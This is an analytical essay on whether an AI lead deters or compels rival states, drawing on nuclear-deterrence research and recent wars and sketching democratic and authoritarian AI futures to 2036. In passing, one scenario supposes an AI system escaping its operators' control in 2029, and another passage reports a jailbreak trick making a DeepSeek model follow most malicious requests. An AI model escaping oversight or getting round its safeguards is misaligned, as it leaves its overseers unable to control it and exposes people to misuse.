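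Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more warheads was more likely to win. He reasons that this side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one. His 52 entries cover only 26 confrontations, each counted once from each side.

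*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) rechecked Kroenig's link between nuclear superiority and winning crises. In his published version, a link this strong would arise by chance only about 0.3 per cent of the time if superiority made no difference. Correcting an error in how the data grouped the crises raised that figure to 3.9 per cent, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 7.2 per cent, above the usual limit of 5 per cent. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having an arsenal that could survive a first strike. If they are right, a survivable arsenal helps more than a superior one, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

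The two sides also define success differently. In Kroenig's source data, the 1991 Gulf War counts as an American success because the coalition won it, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure because Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait. Their definition suits a study of coercion better, since a successful threat makes war unnecessary.

Kroenig (2013) replied that something must be wrong with their data, because some of their results imply that weak states coerce better than strong ones. He made a better argument with Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). They used the same data to count how often states made threats at all. Nuclear-armed states made them about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states about once in every 16,000. None of the 49 threats by nuclear-armed states was against a state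 with a larger arsenal.

| What is counted | Nuclear-armed challengers | Other challengers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful threats, 1918–2001 | 20% | 32% | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
| Successful threats since 1945 | 10 of 49 (20%) | 16 of 69 (23%) | Good Authority |
| Successes per opportunity since 1945 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 69,000 | Good Authority |

The second row shows that most of the apparent disadvantage of nuclear states comes from including the years before 1945. The nuclear states in the third row include the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had large armed forces and interests all over the world. They would probably have made more threats than smaller states even without the bomb. The absence of threats against stronger nuclear powers is not very surprising, because there were so few of them. If 2 per cent of the possible targets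 had larger arsenals and states chose targets at random, only about one of the 49 threats would have been against such a state.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object that both camps mostly count threats that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They found only ten demands since 1945 that came with an open or tacit nuclear threat. Three plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

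They explain this mixed record by separating threats the target could foresee from those it couldn't. A government that enters a crisis knowing about its opponent's arsenal has already decided to bear the risk, so the arsenal is unlikely to change its mind later. Japan in 1945 had made no such decision, because it didn't know the bomb existed. By this reasoning, a publicly known AI lead would add little leverage once a crisis had begun, while a sudden, secret advance could add a lot. But a secret advance can't deter anyone beforehand, so deterring a crisis and gaining leverage during one call for opposite policies on secrecy.

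The argument over nuclear superiority continues. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that those who think superiority matters use historical evidence selectively. But even the sceptics generally accept that nuclear weapons deter attacks on the states that own them. Sechser and Fuhrmann call the weapons irreplaceable for self-defence, and have found elsewhere that an alliance with a nuclear-armed state helps protect a country from challengers.

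Wars against nuclear-armed states are nevertheless common. Avey counts 16 wars between a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one from 1945 to 2010, and 19 between two non-nuclear states. In 2010 there were about ten times as many pairs of non-nuclear states as pairs in which only one side had the bomb, so a pair of the second kind was much more likely to fight. This doesn't mean that the bomb caused the wars, since nuclear powers fight far from home more often than other states do.

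Avey argues that a weaker state looks for ways to fight that don't threaten the nuclear power's survival. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 to recover land Israel had occupied in 1967, a much more limited aim than destroying Israel. A state facing a stronger AI power could similarly decide against invading but continue to use hacking, blockades or attacks on outlying islands.

### Precision weapons and stealth

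The American lead in guided bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation lasted much longer than the nuclear monopoly. The F-117 stealth attack aircraft entered service in 1983, and no other country fielded a stealth combat aircraft until China's J-20 in 2017. In 1991 the United States and its partners drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks, although fewer than one in ten of their bombs were guided. By 2003 about two-thirds were guided, and American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. Michael Horowitz recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that commentators in the 1990s spoke of a "revolution in military affairs".

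Several governments refused American demands even though everyone had seen what these weapons could do. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats includes demands that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo in 1998, that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors the same year, and that Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden in 1998 and al-Qaeda's leaders in 2001. Serbia did withdraw from Kosovo in June 1999, after NATO had bombed it for 78 days. The weapons helped to compel the withdrawal after the threat of them had failed.

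Deterrence may have worked in two cases. In October 1994 Saddam Hussein moved elite divisions towards Kuwait again, and pulled them back after the United States rushed forces to the region. The memory of 1991 probably influenced him, but he may only have been pressing for an end to sanctions. In March 1996, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. China didn't attack, though it may never have planned to. But the Chinese armed forces had seen the American lead they had to overcome, and China spent the next quarter of a century building missiles that could keep American carriers away.

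Precision weapons were less useful against insurgents. The Taliban lost Kabul in 2001, fought for 20 years with rifles and roadside bombs, and returned to power in 2021. They had nothing like American technology, but they were willing to fight longer.

A lead as large as the one over Iraq is also unusual. Paul Scharre of CNAS, in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), cites political scientist Stephen Biddle's study of land wars between 1956 and 1992, which found that the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. Amodei suggested that a three-year gap in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines. A gap of that size was ordinary with tanks and artillery, and skill often decided the result. AI is improving much faster than tanks did, so three years may mean more today, but no war has yet tested the comparison.

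### Drones and AI in Ukraine and Iran

Scharre argues that the United States won't get another lead like the one it had in stealth, because cheap drones and AI models are spreading to everyone. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Drones now cause most Russian casualties. Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years with drone boats and missiles. A $300,000 drone boat can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions.

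Ukraine built most of this force after Russia invaded in February 2022, so it couldn't have deterred the invasion. American technology didn't deter it either, but President Biden had said two months earlier that sending American troops to Ukraine was "not on the table". Russian leaders could therefore expect not to face American soldiers, however good they thought American weapons were. This makes the invasion better evidence about how commitment affects deterrence than about how technology does.

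Russia's nuclear threats probably had some influence on NATO too, as Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, accepts. NATO governments sent Ukraine weapons but kept their own armies out of the war, and Russia did not invade the NATO countries that supplied them. Each side seems to have deterred the other from open war, but neither deterred much short of that.

The 2026 war with Iran was a more direct test of American superiority. From 28 February to 8 April, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, or over 300 a day. They used large language models, through a targeting system called Maven, to rank targets and plan strikes, sometimes while aircraft were already in the air. Scharre thinks this was the first significant use of such models in battle.

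Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed an early-warning aircraft worth $300 million. The United States used about half its Patriot missiles. A Patriot costs around $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so shooting down a drone with a Patriot could cost more than 100 times as much as the drone. The Merops, a new American interceptor, costs about $15,000 and would make interception cheaper than the drone if factories could make enough of them.

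When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government still held power and controlled traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. American superiority had not stopped Iran from retaliating or forced it to accept Washington's aims. But a country already under heavy attack has little to gain by holding back, so we can't infer from Iran's retaliation whether superiority can deter a country at peace. The war is stronger evidence against using a technological lead to compel a rival.

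Scharre says the United States and China are now at "essentially technological parity" in AI. That is too strong for hacking, where the best American models did much better than Kimi K3 in July. He argues more persuasively that whoever adopts a technology well can beat whoever had it first. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but put the air force in charge of naval aviation and fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War.

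### Did invention or widespread use decide who rose?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks a country's rise depends more on general-purpose technologies, which can improve almost every industry, than on dominating a new industry such as cotton or chemicals, the explanation many historians give. These technologies take decades to spread, and the country with enough ordinary engineers and mechanics to put them to use gains most.

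Ding tests this on three periods. In the first industrial revolution, Britain had many people who could build and repair machines, while France had elite engineering schools but fewer skilled mechanics. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through far more of its factories and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake them, but the United States pulled further ahead as computers spread through its offices, shops and banks.

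Economic historians dispute how well the British case fits. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that productivity growth during the industrial revolution was concentrated in a few industries, including cotton, which favours the older explanation. Peter Temin answered in 1997 that Britain was also exporting many other manufactured goods, which suggests that progress was broader. Three cases are also very few for a general theory, especially when the United States, which had a huge home market and plenty of land and fuel, was the winner in two of them.

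AI may also break the pattern because, unlike cotton machinery, it can help to design better versions of itself. If that feedback became as strong as in the RAND simulations that led to dominance, being first could matter more than it did with steam or electricity. Otherwise, Ding's theory suggests watching how widely Chinese and American firms use AI, where the contest is closer than in chips.

Ding's theory concerns economic power, which has not reliably deterred attacks. In January 1917 Germany decided to sink merchant ships without warning, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the First World War. The United States had the largest economy in the world but a small army, and German commanders wrongly expected to defeat Britain before American troops could arrive in strength.

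Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is more troubling for supporters of export controls. The American economy was about five times as large as Japan's, and the United States supplied around four-fifths of Japan's oil. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil. Japan had enough oil in reserve for less than two years of war, and American shipyards were building a fleet that Japan could never match. Japan's leaders concluded that they had to withdraw from their conquests or fight soon, and they chose to fight.

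China is in a much less desperate position than Japan was in 1941. A shortage of advanced chips slows its AI companies, but it doesn't stop its ships from sailing, and China can keep improving its own chips. The 1941 case is a warning about combining a growing lead with a cut-off that makes waiting intolerable for the rival.

### The American lead in finding software flaws

Since April 2026 American companies have had a lead closer to the one their leaders describe. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected technology firms, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI gave thousands of vetted security experts access to its tools. Scharre reports an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that anyone would be able to download a model with comparable abilities within 12 to 18 months. By that estimate the head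 start will end between April and October 2027.

It's too early to tell whether this lead has made hostile states attack less. The Volt Typhoon hackers kept access to some American networks for at least five years, so some intrusions from 2026 may stay hidden until the 2030s.

Counts of reported attacks can't establish whether a lead deters hacking either, because better AI also helps defenders notice attacks. Suppose a state made 100 intrusions a year and its victims detected 20 per cent of them. If it cut its intrusions to 60 and the victims detected 40 per cent, reported attacks would rise from 20 to 24, even though the lead had reduced hacking by two-fifths.

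A better test would compare organisations that received the new tools early with similar ones that didn't. If intruders gave up on the protected group without moving to the others, that would be good evidence of deterrence by denial. If they moved from banks and browser makers to small hospitals and water companies, the lead would have protected some people at the expense of others. It would also help to know whether foreign governments had abandoned access they already had, but only those governments and perhaps a few intelligence agencies could say.

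### Selection effects and small numbers

Successful deterrence is hard to find in any of these records because it usually leaves no crisis to count. If Stalin dropped a plan in 1947 because he feared American bombs, and had never mentioned the plan to anyone, historians have no record of it. Failures of deterrence are recorded, so a list of challenges to a leading power will make its lead look less useful than it was.

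Success rates can similarly mislead when stronger states ask for more. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, imagines strong states that demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30 per cent. If both succeed half the time, the strong states gain 45 per cent on average and the weak ones 15. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for selection effects by comparing the stakes of different crises and modelling who makes threats, and their results didn't change much. But they classified the stakes only by broad subject, such as territory or policy, which doesn't show how much a challenger demanded.

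There are also too few cases to give precise answers. Three successes in ten nuclear threats are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. There has been only one nuclear monopoly, and it coincided with Soviet exhaustion after a world war. The United States, the leader in most of the modern cases, was also richer than its opponents, had more allies and was an ocean away from most of its opponents, so these cases can't isolate the effect of its technology.

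Records of rival leaders' private discussions would help more than additional counts of crises. The Soviet order about Hokkaido became public decades later, and even that document gives only the official reason, avoiding "conflicts and misunderstandings with the allies". Historians may have to wait at least as long for the Chinese files they need to judge whether American AI restrained Beijing in 2026.

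## What would ten years of democratic leadership in AI look like?

A democratic lead that lasted until 2036 would have to survive three American presidential elections, years of factory building and probably at least one crisis over Taiwan. Two futures can help show where it might fail, one in which democracies stay ahead and one in which an authoritarian state leads. Both start in December 2026 and cover the same six topics in December 2028, 2031 and 2036: frontier models, chips and factories, the military balance, other countries' choices, civil liberties and AI safety.

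The futures are illustrations, not forecasts. Some scenario writers do try to predict, and the stated goal of *AI 2027*, which has "slowdown" and "race" endings, is predictive accuracy. But in January 2026 OpenAI called the race between the United States and China "complex and challenging to forecast", according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China* (2026).

Each step has a label. *Published* means a company or researcher has described it in a scenario or proposal, *model* means it comes from a calculation with stated assumptions, and *inference* means it is a judgement based on the evidence of 2026 and history. A published step isn't necessarily more likely than the others, since Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote scenarios that support policies that would benefit them.

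Both futures also assume that AI progress continues at roughly its 2026 pace, with AI doing more of the research but people still directing it. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) finds it plausible that progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and the five scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* cover a similar range. If progress stalled, China could catch up and a lead in models would soon stop mattering.

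### 2028: a wider lead

In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing (*published*), so China can't match the American models of that year until 2029 or 2030. In the first future, the lead is 18 months, the middle of that range.

To have an 18-month lead by December 2028, the United States would have to widen its current lead quickly. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so the best of them now roughly match American models from May 2026. If they were 18 months behind by then, they would match American models from June 2027. Chinese developers would have taken 24 months to make the progress that American developers made in 13 (*model*).

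| Lead in December 2028 | Chinese models then match American models from | Chinese pace as a share of the American pace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | May 2028 | 100% |
| 12 months | December 2027 | 79% |
| 18 months | June 2027 | 54% |
| 24 months | December 2026 | 29% |

At the top of Anthropic's range, China would need two years to match today's American models. That is hard to believe after Moonshot's progress in October. An 18-month lead is more plausible, because METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If American laboratories kept up a doubled pace and Chinese laboratories didn't speed up, the lead would reach about 19 months. But Chinese laboratories would probably speed up too.

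Anthropic's scenario depends on the United States adopting three groups of policies. The first would stop chip smuggling, China's use of foreign data centres and its purchases of chipmaking equipment. The second would punish distillation and make clear that the practice is illegal. The third would promote American AI abroad. Washington has started on the first group. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to control remote access to chips, and the Commerce Department's November rule now restricts that access, although a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than a law. Smuggling will be harder to stop. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

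Sam Brannen of OpenAI's investigations team describes two other routes to an American lead in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, an issue of the company's newsletter, *The Prompt* (2025). Brannen's four scenarios cover about two years and depend on how much compute each country has and how widely people use its AI. In "America's AI Century", the United States removes its infrastructure bottlenecks and opens a commanding lead in both models and adoption. In "The US Standard", American data-centre construction slows and China produces more compute, but Chinese models still lag and American companies win customers through trust, innovation and alliances (*published*).

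The second scenario is useful because the United States leads in it without winning the contest over chips and electricity. It also weakens an argument OpenAI makes in its lobbying. The company's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) warns that a growing shortage of electricity threatens American leadership, but "The US Standard" suggests that trusted products and good alliances could make up for some of that shortage.

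The first future combines these routes. By the end of 2028 the United States has about 11 times as much compute as China (*published*), the ratio Anthropic cites for a world with tighter controls. The military balance has hardly changed (*inference*). Better models have helped defenders fix software, but most of the ships, missiles and drones in service were built before the 18-month lead.

Anthropic expects Chinese AI companies to compete only in a narrow group of autocracies (*published*). This is the least convincing part of its scenario, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. A commentator who republished *AI Global Scenario-Planning* from a Chinese perspective argues that distrust of Chinese technology is mainly Western. They expect countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia to choose what is available and affordable. In the first future,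 therefore, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe use American models for sensitive work, while Brazil and Indonesia use both American and Chinese models (*inference*).

The first future bases its civil liberties protections on Amodei's June 2026 proposals. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons domestically and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's (*published*). He also suggests that a court or legal panel could control an off switch for autonomous weapons. In this future, Congress has passed the weapons ban and the limit on data purchases by 2028, but not the off switch, which the Pentagon opposes for the same reason it opposed Anthropic's limits on Claude (*inference*).

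Amodei also proposes that independent testers check the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a dangerous model (*published*). In the first future, the United States and its main allies have adopted this system by 2028 (*inference*).

Anthropic cites figures on Chinese laboratories to support its claim that American leadership would be safer. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. American government testers also found that, when they used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence that American companies do more to prevent misuse. It is much weaker evidence that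 they can control their own systems, as OpenAI's trouble with its agents showed.

### What the factories have to do by 2031

The lead can't do much to stop an invasion until allied factories turn it into equipment. As *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out, the American government can't set production targets or direct investment as Beijing can. It can, however, offer subsidies, guarantee prices and place large orders. The table lists some plans that governments and companies had announced by early 2026.

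| Need | Published plan | Target date | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made outside Taiwan | TSMC's second and third factories in Arizona | About 2027 and 2030 | About 70% of TSMC's most advanced capacity would stay outside Arizona, mostly in Taiwan |
| Chips made in Japan | Rapidus, a new company, mass-produces 2-nanometre chips | 2027 | Experience of mass production |
| Chips made in Europe | 20% of world output by value | 2030 | EU auditors expected only 11.7% |
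| Electricity | Ten large American reactors under construction | 2030 | Few would be running by 2036 |
| Robots | South Korea has a million in industry and services | 2030 | Similar growth in larger economies |
| Magnets | MP Materials opens a Pentagon-backed American plant, taking its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year | 2028 | China makes well over 200,000 tonnes |
| Raw materials | The EU gets no more than 65% of any strategic material from one outside country | 2030 | One country could still supply most of it |
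| Drones | Taiwan makes 15,000 a month | 2028 | Ukraine already makes about 20 times as many |

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. At that pace, a factory meant to supply chips by the end of 2031 would have to be announced by mid-2027.

Electricity is a bigger problem. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the whole American system had 1,251, according to OpenAI (2025). At that rate, China adds the equivalent of the entire American system about every three years. This comparison overstates China's advantage, because much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which don't run all the time. But China also had 33 nuclear reactors under construction, and the United States had none. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls energy "China's expanding edge" and hardware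 the clearest American advantage.

American companies can avoid some of the shortage by building data centres abroad, including in undemocratic countries with plenty of energy. Amodei warns that those governments could seize the data centres and use the AI inside. He considers this a smaller risk than China leading in AI, because a government that seized a data centre could run existing models but wouldn't gain the ability to develop better ones.

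The allies are also installing robots too slowly. Chinese factories added about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany added about 136,000 between them, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The four would have to more than double their annual installations to stop falling further behind.

Reducing dependence on Chinese materials is easier, because the allies don't have to replace China completely. By the earlier formula for a hard-to-replace material, losing a supplier raises costs tenfold if it has 90 per cent of the market, but less than threefold if it has 65 per cent. The allies could therefore remove most of China's leverage while still buying most of their magnets from China.

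In the first future, the chip and magnet plants open a year or two late, and electricity and robots remain Chinese strengths (*inference*). China still makes more drones, but Taiwan and its partners build enough sea mines, missiles and drones to make a landing very difficult, which requires much less manufacturing than matching China's drone output.

### 2031: a crisis over Taiwan

In the spring of 2031, Taiwan agrees to connect its air defences to an AI network that the United States shares with Japan. Beijing announces that its coast guard will inspect every ship bound for the island. American and Japanese warships begin escorting freighters, and China's leaders have to decide whether to invade (*inference*). The democratic lead in AI has already failed to deter the inspections, much as the American nuclear monopoly failed to deter the Berlin blockade.

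As before, China's leaders attack if pV − C is greater than S, the value of waiting. The numbers here are invented. Taking the island is worth 100 to them (V), and they put the expected harm from losses and sanctions at 40 (C). They think there is a 60 per cent chance that Taiwan's friends will fight, and that a landing has a 15 per cent chance of success if those friends fight and 40 per cent if they don't. So p, the overall chance of success, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.25, and an attack is worth 25 − 40 = −15.

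The new defences have made a large difference. If the landing's chances without them had been 40 and 70 per cent, p would have been 0.52 and the attack would have been worth 12.

What China's leaders do next depends on how they see the following five years, and two versions of the crisis lead to opposite results.

In the first version, an AI system escaped its operators' control in 2029, and American companies gave up part of their lead to do safety work. The lead has fallen from 18 months to 12 (*inference*). China's leaders have seen the gap narrow and think they have a good chance of catching up by 2036.

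In the second version, the companies kept going, and the lead grew by 20 per cent a year to about 28 months (*model*). The United States has also begun launching interceptors that might one day stop Chinese missiles. Beijing sees an even chance that Washington will soon be able to dictate to it.

| How China's leaders see it | Restraint | Preventive attack |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 months | 28 months |
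| Value of attacking | −15 | −15 |
| Chance that China catches up by 2036 (worth 20) | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that it stays behind but secure (worth 0) | 45% | 30% |
| Chance that Washington can dictate to it (worth −60) | 5% | 50% |
| Value of waiting (S) | 7 | −26 |
| Decision | Holds back | Attacks |

In the first version, the better defences prevent an attack. Waiting is worth 7 to China, so it would have attacked if an attack had still been worth 12. Instead, it stops the inspections after several weeks in return for a delay in connecting the air defences, though nobody outside Beijing can be sure why.

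In the second version, China attacks even though it expects to fail three times out of four. The longer lead might also have improved Taiwan's defences, but even if that had cut p to 0.15, attacking would have been worth −25, still slightly better than −26 for waiting. Protecting China's nuclear forces would have worked better. If that had halved the harm China expected from American dominance, from −60 to −30, waiting would have been worth −11 and China would have held back.

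In this version, Beijing might prefer to fire missiles at Taiwan's chip factories rather than attempt a landing, to stop the American lead from growing. Pruet and colleagues make the related argument that unequal computing capacity creates incentives for pre-emption. Destroying the factories would cut off most of the supply of new advanced chips for years, although chips already in American data centres would keep working.

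TSMC's factories in Arizona would make such a strike less useful to China, but they might also make Americans less willing to fight for Taiwan. If Beijing's estimate of the chance that Taiwan's friends would fight fell from 60 to 20 per cent, p would rise from 0.25 to 0.35. Washington would therefore need to strengthen its commitment to Taiwan while moving chip production away from it.

### 2036: a durable advantage, or a narrow one

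If China holds back in 2031, the lead could still grow or shrink. It would go from 12 months at the end of 2031 to about 33 months by the end of 2036 if it grew by 20 per cent a year, or to about four months if it shrank at the same rate (*model*). The compute lead probably shrinks. If the ratio fell from 11 to one in 2028 at the slowest rate in Sytsma's range, it would be about eight to one in 2031 and between four and five to one in 2036 (*model*). Continued American investment could keep the ratio higher.

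Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, the most hopeful source, predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years (*published*). If such AI arrived in 2028, the new treatments would appear by some time between 2033 and 2038. In a commentary on the essay, North (2025) replies that governments would need much longer to agree on how to pay for the doctors and nurses.

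Amodei's coalition of democracies would offer such benefits to new members. In his June essay, he suggests that members might also agree to approve new drugs together and help each other through waves of job losses. Ideally, every country would eventually join (*published*). North doubts that the offer would change much. Amodei models it on Atoms for Peace, which North calls a "damp squib" that left the nuclear stand-off in place.

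A more likely result is that India, Brazil and Indonesia accept the medicines and keep buying Chinese robots, while China remains authoritarian, rich and somewhat behind in AI (*inference*). Amodei hopes for more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he raises the possibility that people can't accept autocracy at all once AI can make repression permanent, and he says some uses of AI for repression should count as crimes against humanity. But if the coalition made the end of autocracy its official aim, China's leaders would see much less value in waiting, and the danger of a preventive attack would return.

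Whether the two countries would cooperate on safety is also uncertain. Anthropic believes that talks with China work best when the United States has a large advantage. ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* takes nearly the opposite view and welcomes the narrowing gap between the superpowers, because any global rules need the support of both. The first future suggests a compromise, in which a lead of about a year leaves time for safety work but is small enough for Beijing to tolerate (*inference*).

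If China attacks in 2031, the situation in 2036 is much worse. New chip factories take roughly two and a half to six and a half years to build, so replacements for Taiwan's factories open between about 2034 and 2038. Trade between the two sides has collapsed, and so have the talks on AI safety (*inference*). The United States might still have the best models, but its lead would not have prevented the war.

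### Where the path could break

American politics is one of the main weaknesses of a democratic lead, because the export controls, the alliances and the promise to defend Taiwan all have to survive changes of president. ISS Africa argues that the West can keep its dominance only if its alliances survive the Trump administration. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners may come to distrust American technology. The Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic could have this effect.

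A leading country could also stop being democratic. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and points to the United States' recent treatment of weaker countries. Amodei accepts that safeguards are eroding in some democracies. If an American president began ignoring courts and elections in 2033, the United States could still have models a year ahead of its rivals' and several times as many chips. The usual measures of the lead wouldn't change, but allies and American citizens would have much more to fear from it.

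Five signs would suggest that the world is on the path to a stable democratic lead:

1. Chinese models stay at least 12 months behind on a broad index for a full year, including just after a major Chinese release.
2. TSMC's third Arizona factory is producing chips by about 2030, and the allies buy no more than 65 per cent of their magnets from China.
3. Large countries outside the American alliances, such as India or Indonesia, choose American AI for government work under agreements that make it hard for Washington to cut them off.
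4. An American president loses an important court case about surveillance or military AI, and obeys the ruling.
5. As the American lead grows, Beijing keeps using the channel for reporting AI incidents and doesn't prepare to launch its nuclear missiles at the first warning of an attack.

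## What would ten years of authoritarian leadership in AI look like?

China could take the lead by either of two routes. In the deployment route, its models stay a few months behind American ones, but it puts them to work faster. In the full-stack route, it overtakes the United States in models, chips and deployment. Both routes start in December 2026 and use the same dates, six topics, labels and pace of AI progress as the democratic future. The deployment route is far more plausible, but it would give Beijing much less power over other countries.

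### Two scenarios from American companies

The deployment route follows Anthropic's second scenario for 2028. Chinese laboratories stay close behind American ones by distilling their models, renting chips abroad and using American AI in their own research. The AI+ programme then spreads the slightly weaker Chinese models through China's economy and armed forces faster than Americans adopt better ones. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world and sell cheap AI that is "good enough" (*published*).

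Anthropic presents this as a serious defeat, although the gap in models is about the same as today's. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* describes a similar gap, with China three to six months behind through 2028, as an American victory, because the group thinks compute will decide the contest. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* is closer to Anthropic's view, arguing that once models are good enough, a three-month lead can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using AI in military operations. So the gap in models isn't enough on its own to judge either scenario.

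The full-stack route follows "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", one of four futures in OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*. In it, Washington relaxes its export controls, Chinese engineers make technical breakthroughs, and the American economy slows. China then leads in models, chips and adoption, including AI built into devices (*published*). An anonymous commentator who republished the scenarios, and who wants China to succeed, guesses that this one has a 20 per cent chance and that "China's AI+ World", which resembles the deployment route, has a 40 per cent chance.

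### What China would need

The deployment route depends on American chips. According to Anthropic, China can export its own older chips because it meets demand at home with American ones that it buys under licence, smuggles or rents. Getting American chips has become harder since May, with H200 shipments halted and renting restricted. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that strict controls would slow Chinese AI and add little to Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency, which will continue either way.

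The full-stack route requires China to make advanced chips in huge numbers, and lithography is the hardest part. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide. ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components. It had early EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. If China had an equivalent early machine by 2030 and then moved twice as fast as ASML, commercial production would start in about 2036 or 2037 (*model*).

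In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. The prototype produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's machines entered mass production with about 250 watts, nearly 17 times as much, and the light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

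China is closer with older DUV machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion machines, which focus the light through a layer of water. A month earlier, Low and colleagues had forecast that Chinese machines would be used for large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the delivery as an embarrassment for them, but five machines under test at 28 nanometres are a long way from what they forecast. ASML makes about 130 such machines a year, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. At five a year, China would need 36 years to make as many DUV machines as the roughly 180 it imported between 2021 and 2024.

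| Milestone | Estimated date | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 | Langdao Silex, which is developing it |
| Fully Chinese DUV machines and early EUV machines | By 2030 | Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Low and colleagues |
| Chinese DUV machines in large-scale use at 7 nanometres | Mid-2030s | Low and colleagues |
| Chinese EUV machines in large-scale use | Late 2030s | Low and colleagues |
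| Any viable Chinese EUV machine | After 2036 | Experts interviewed by Jo |

Even with the machines, China would have to increase its output enormously. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The American total is 43 times the higher Huawei figure. To close that gap by 2036, Huawei's output would have to grow about 46 per cent a year relative to American output (*model*). OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 processors, and by 2030 a single model could require millions, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

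China also needs high-bandwidth memory, though this is a smaller obstacle than lithography. CXMT, the country's leading maker of working memory, planned to mass-produce the HBM3 generation in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix. A company that far behind can supply memory for chips that run AI for customers, but it will struggle to supply memory for the best training chips.

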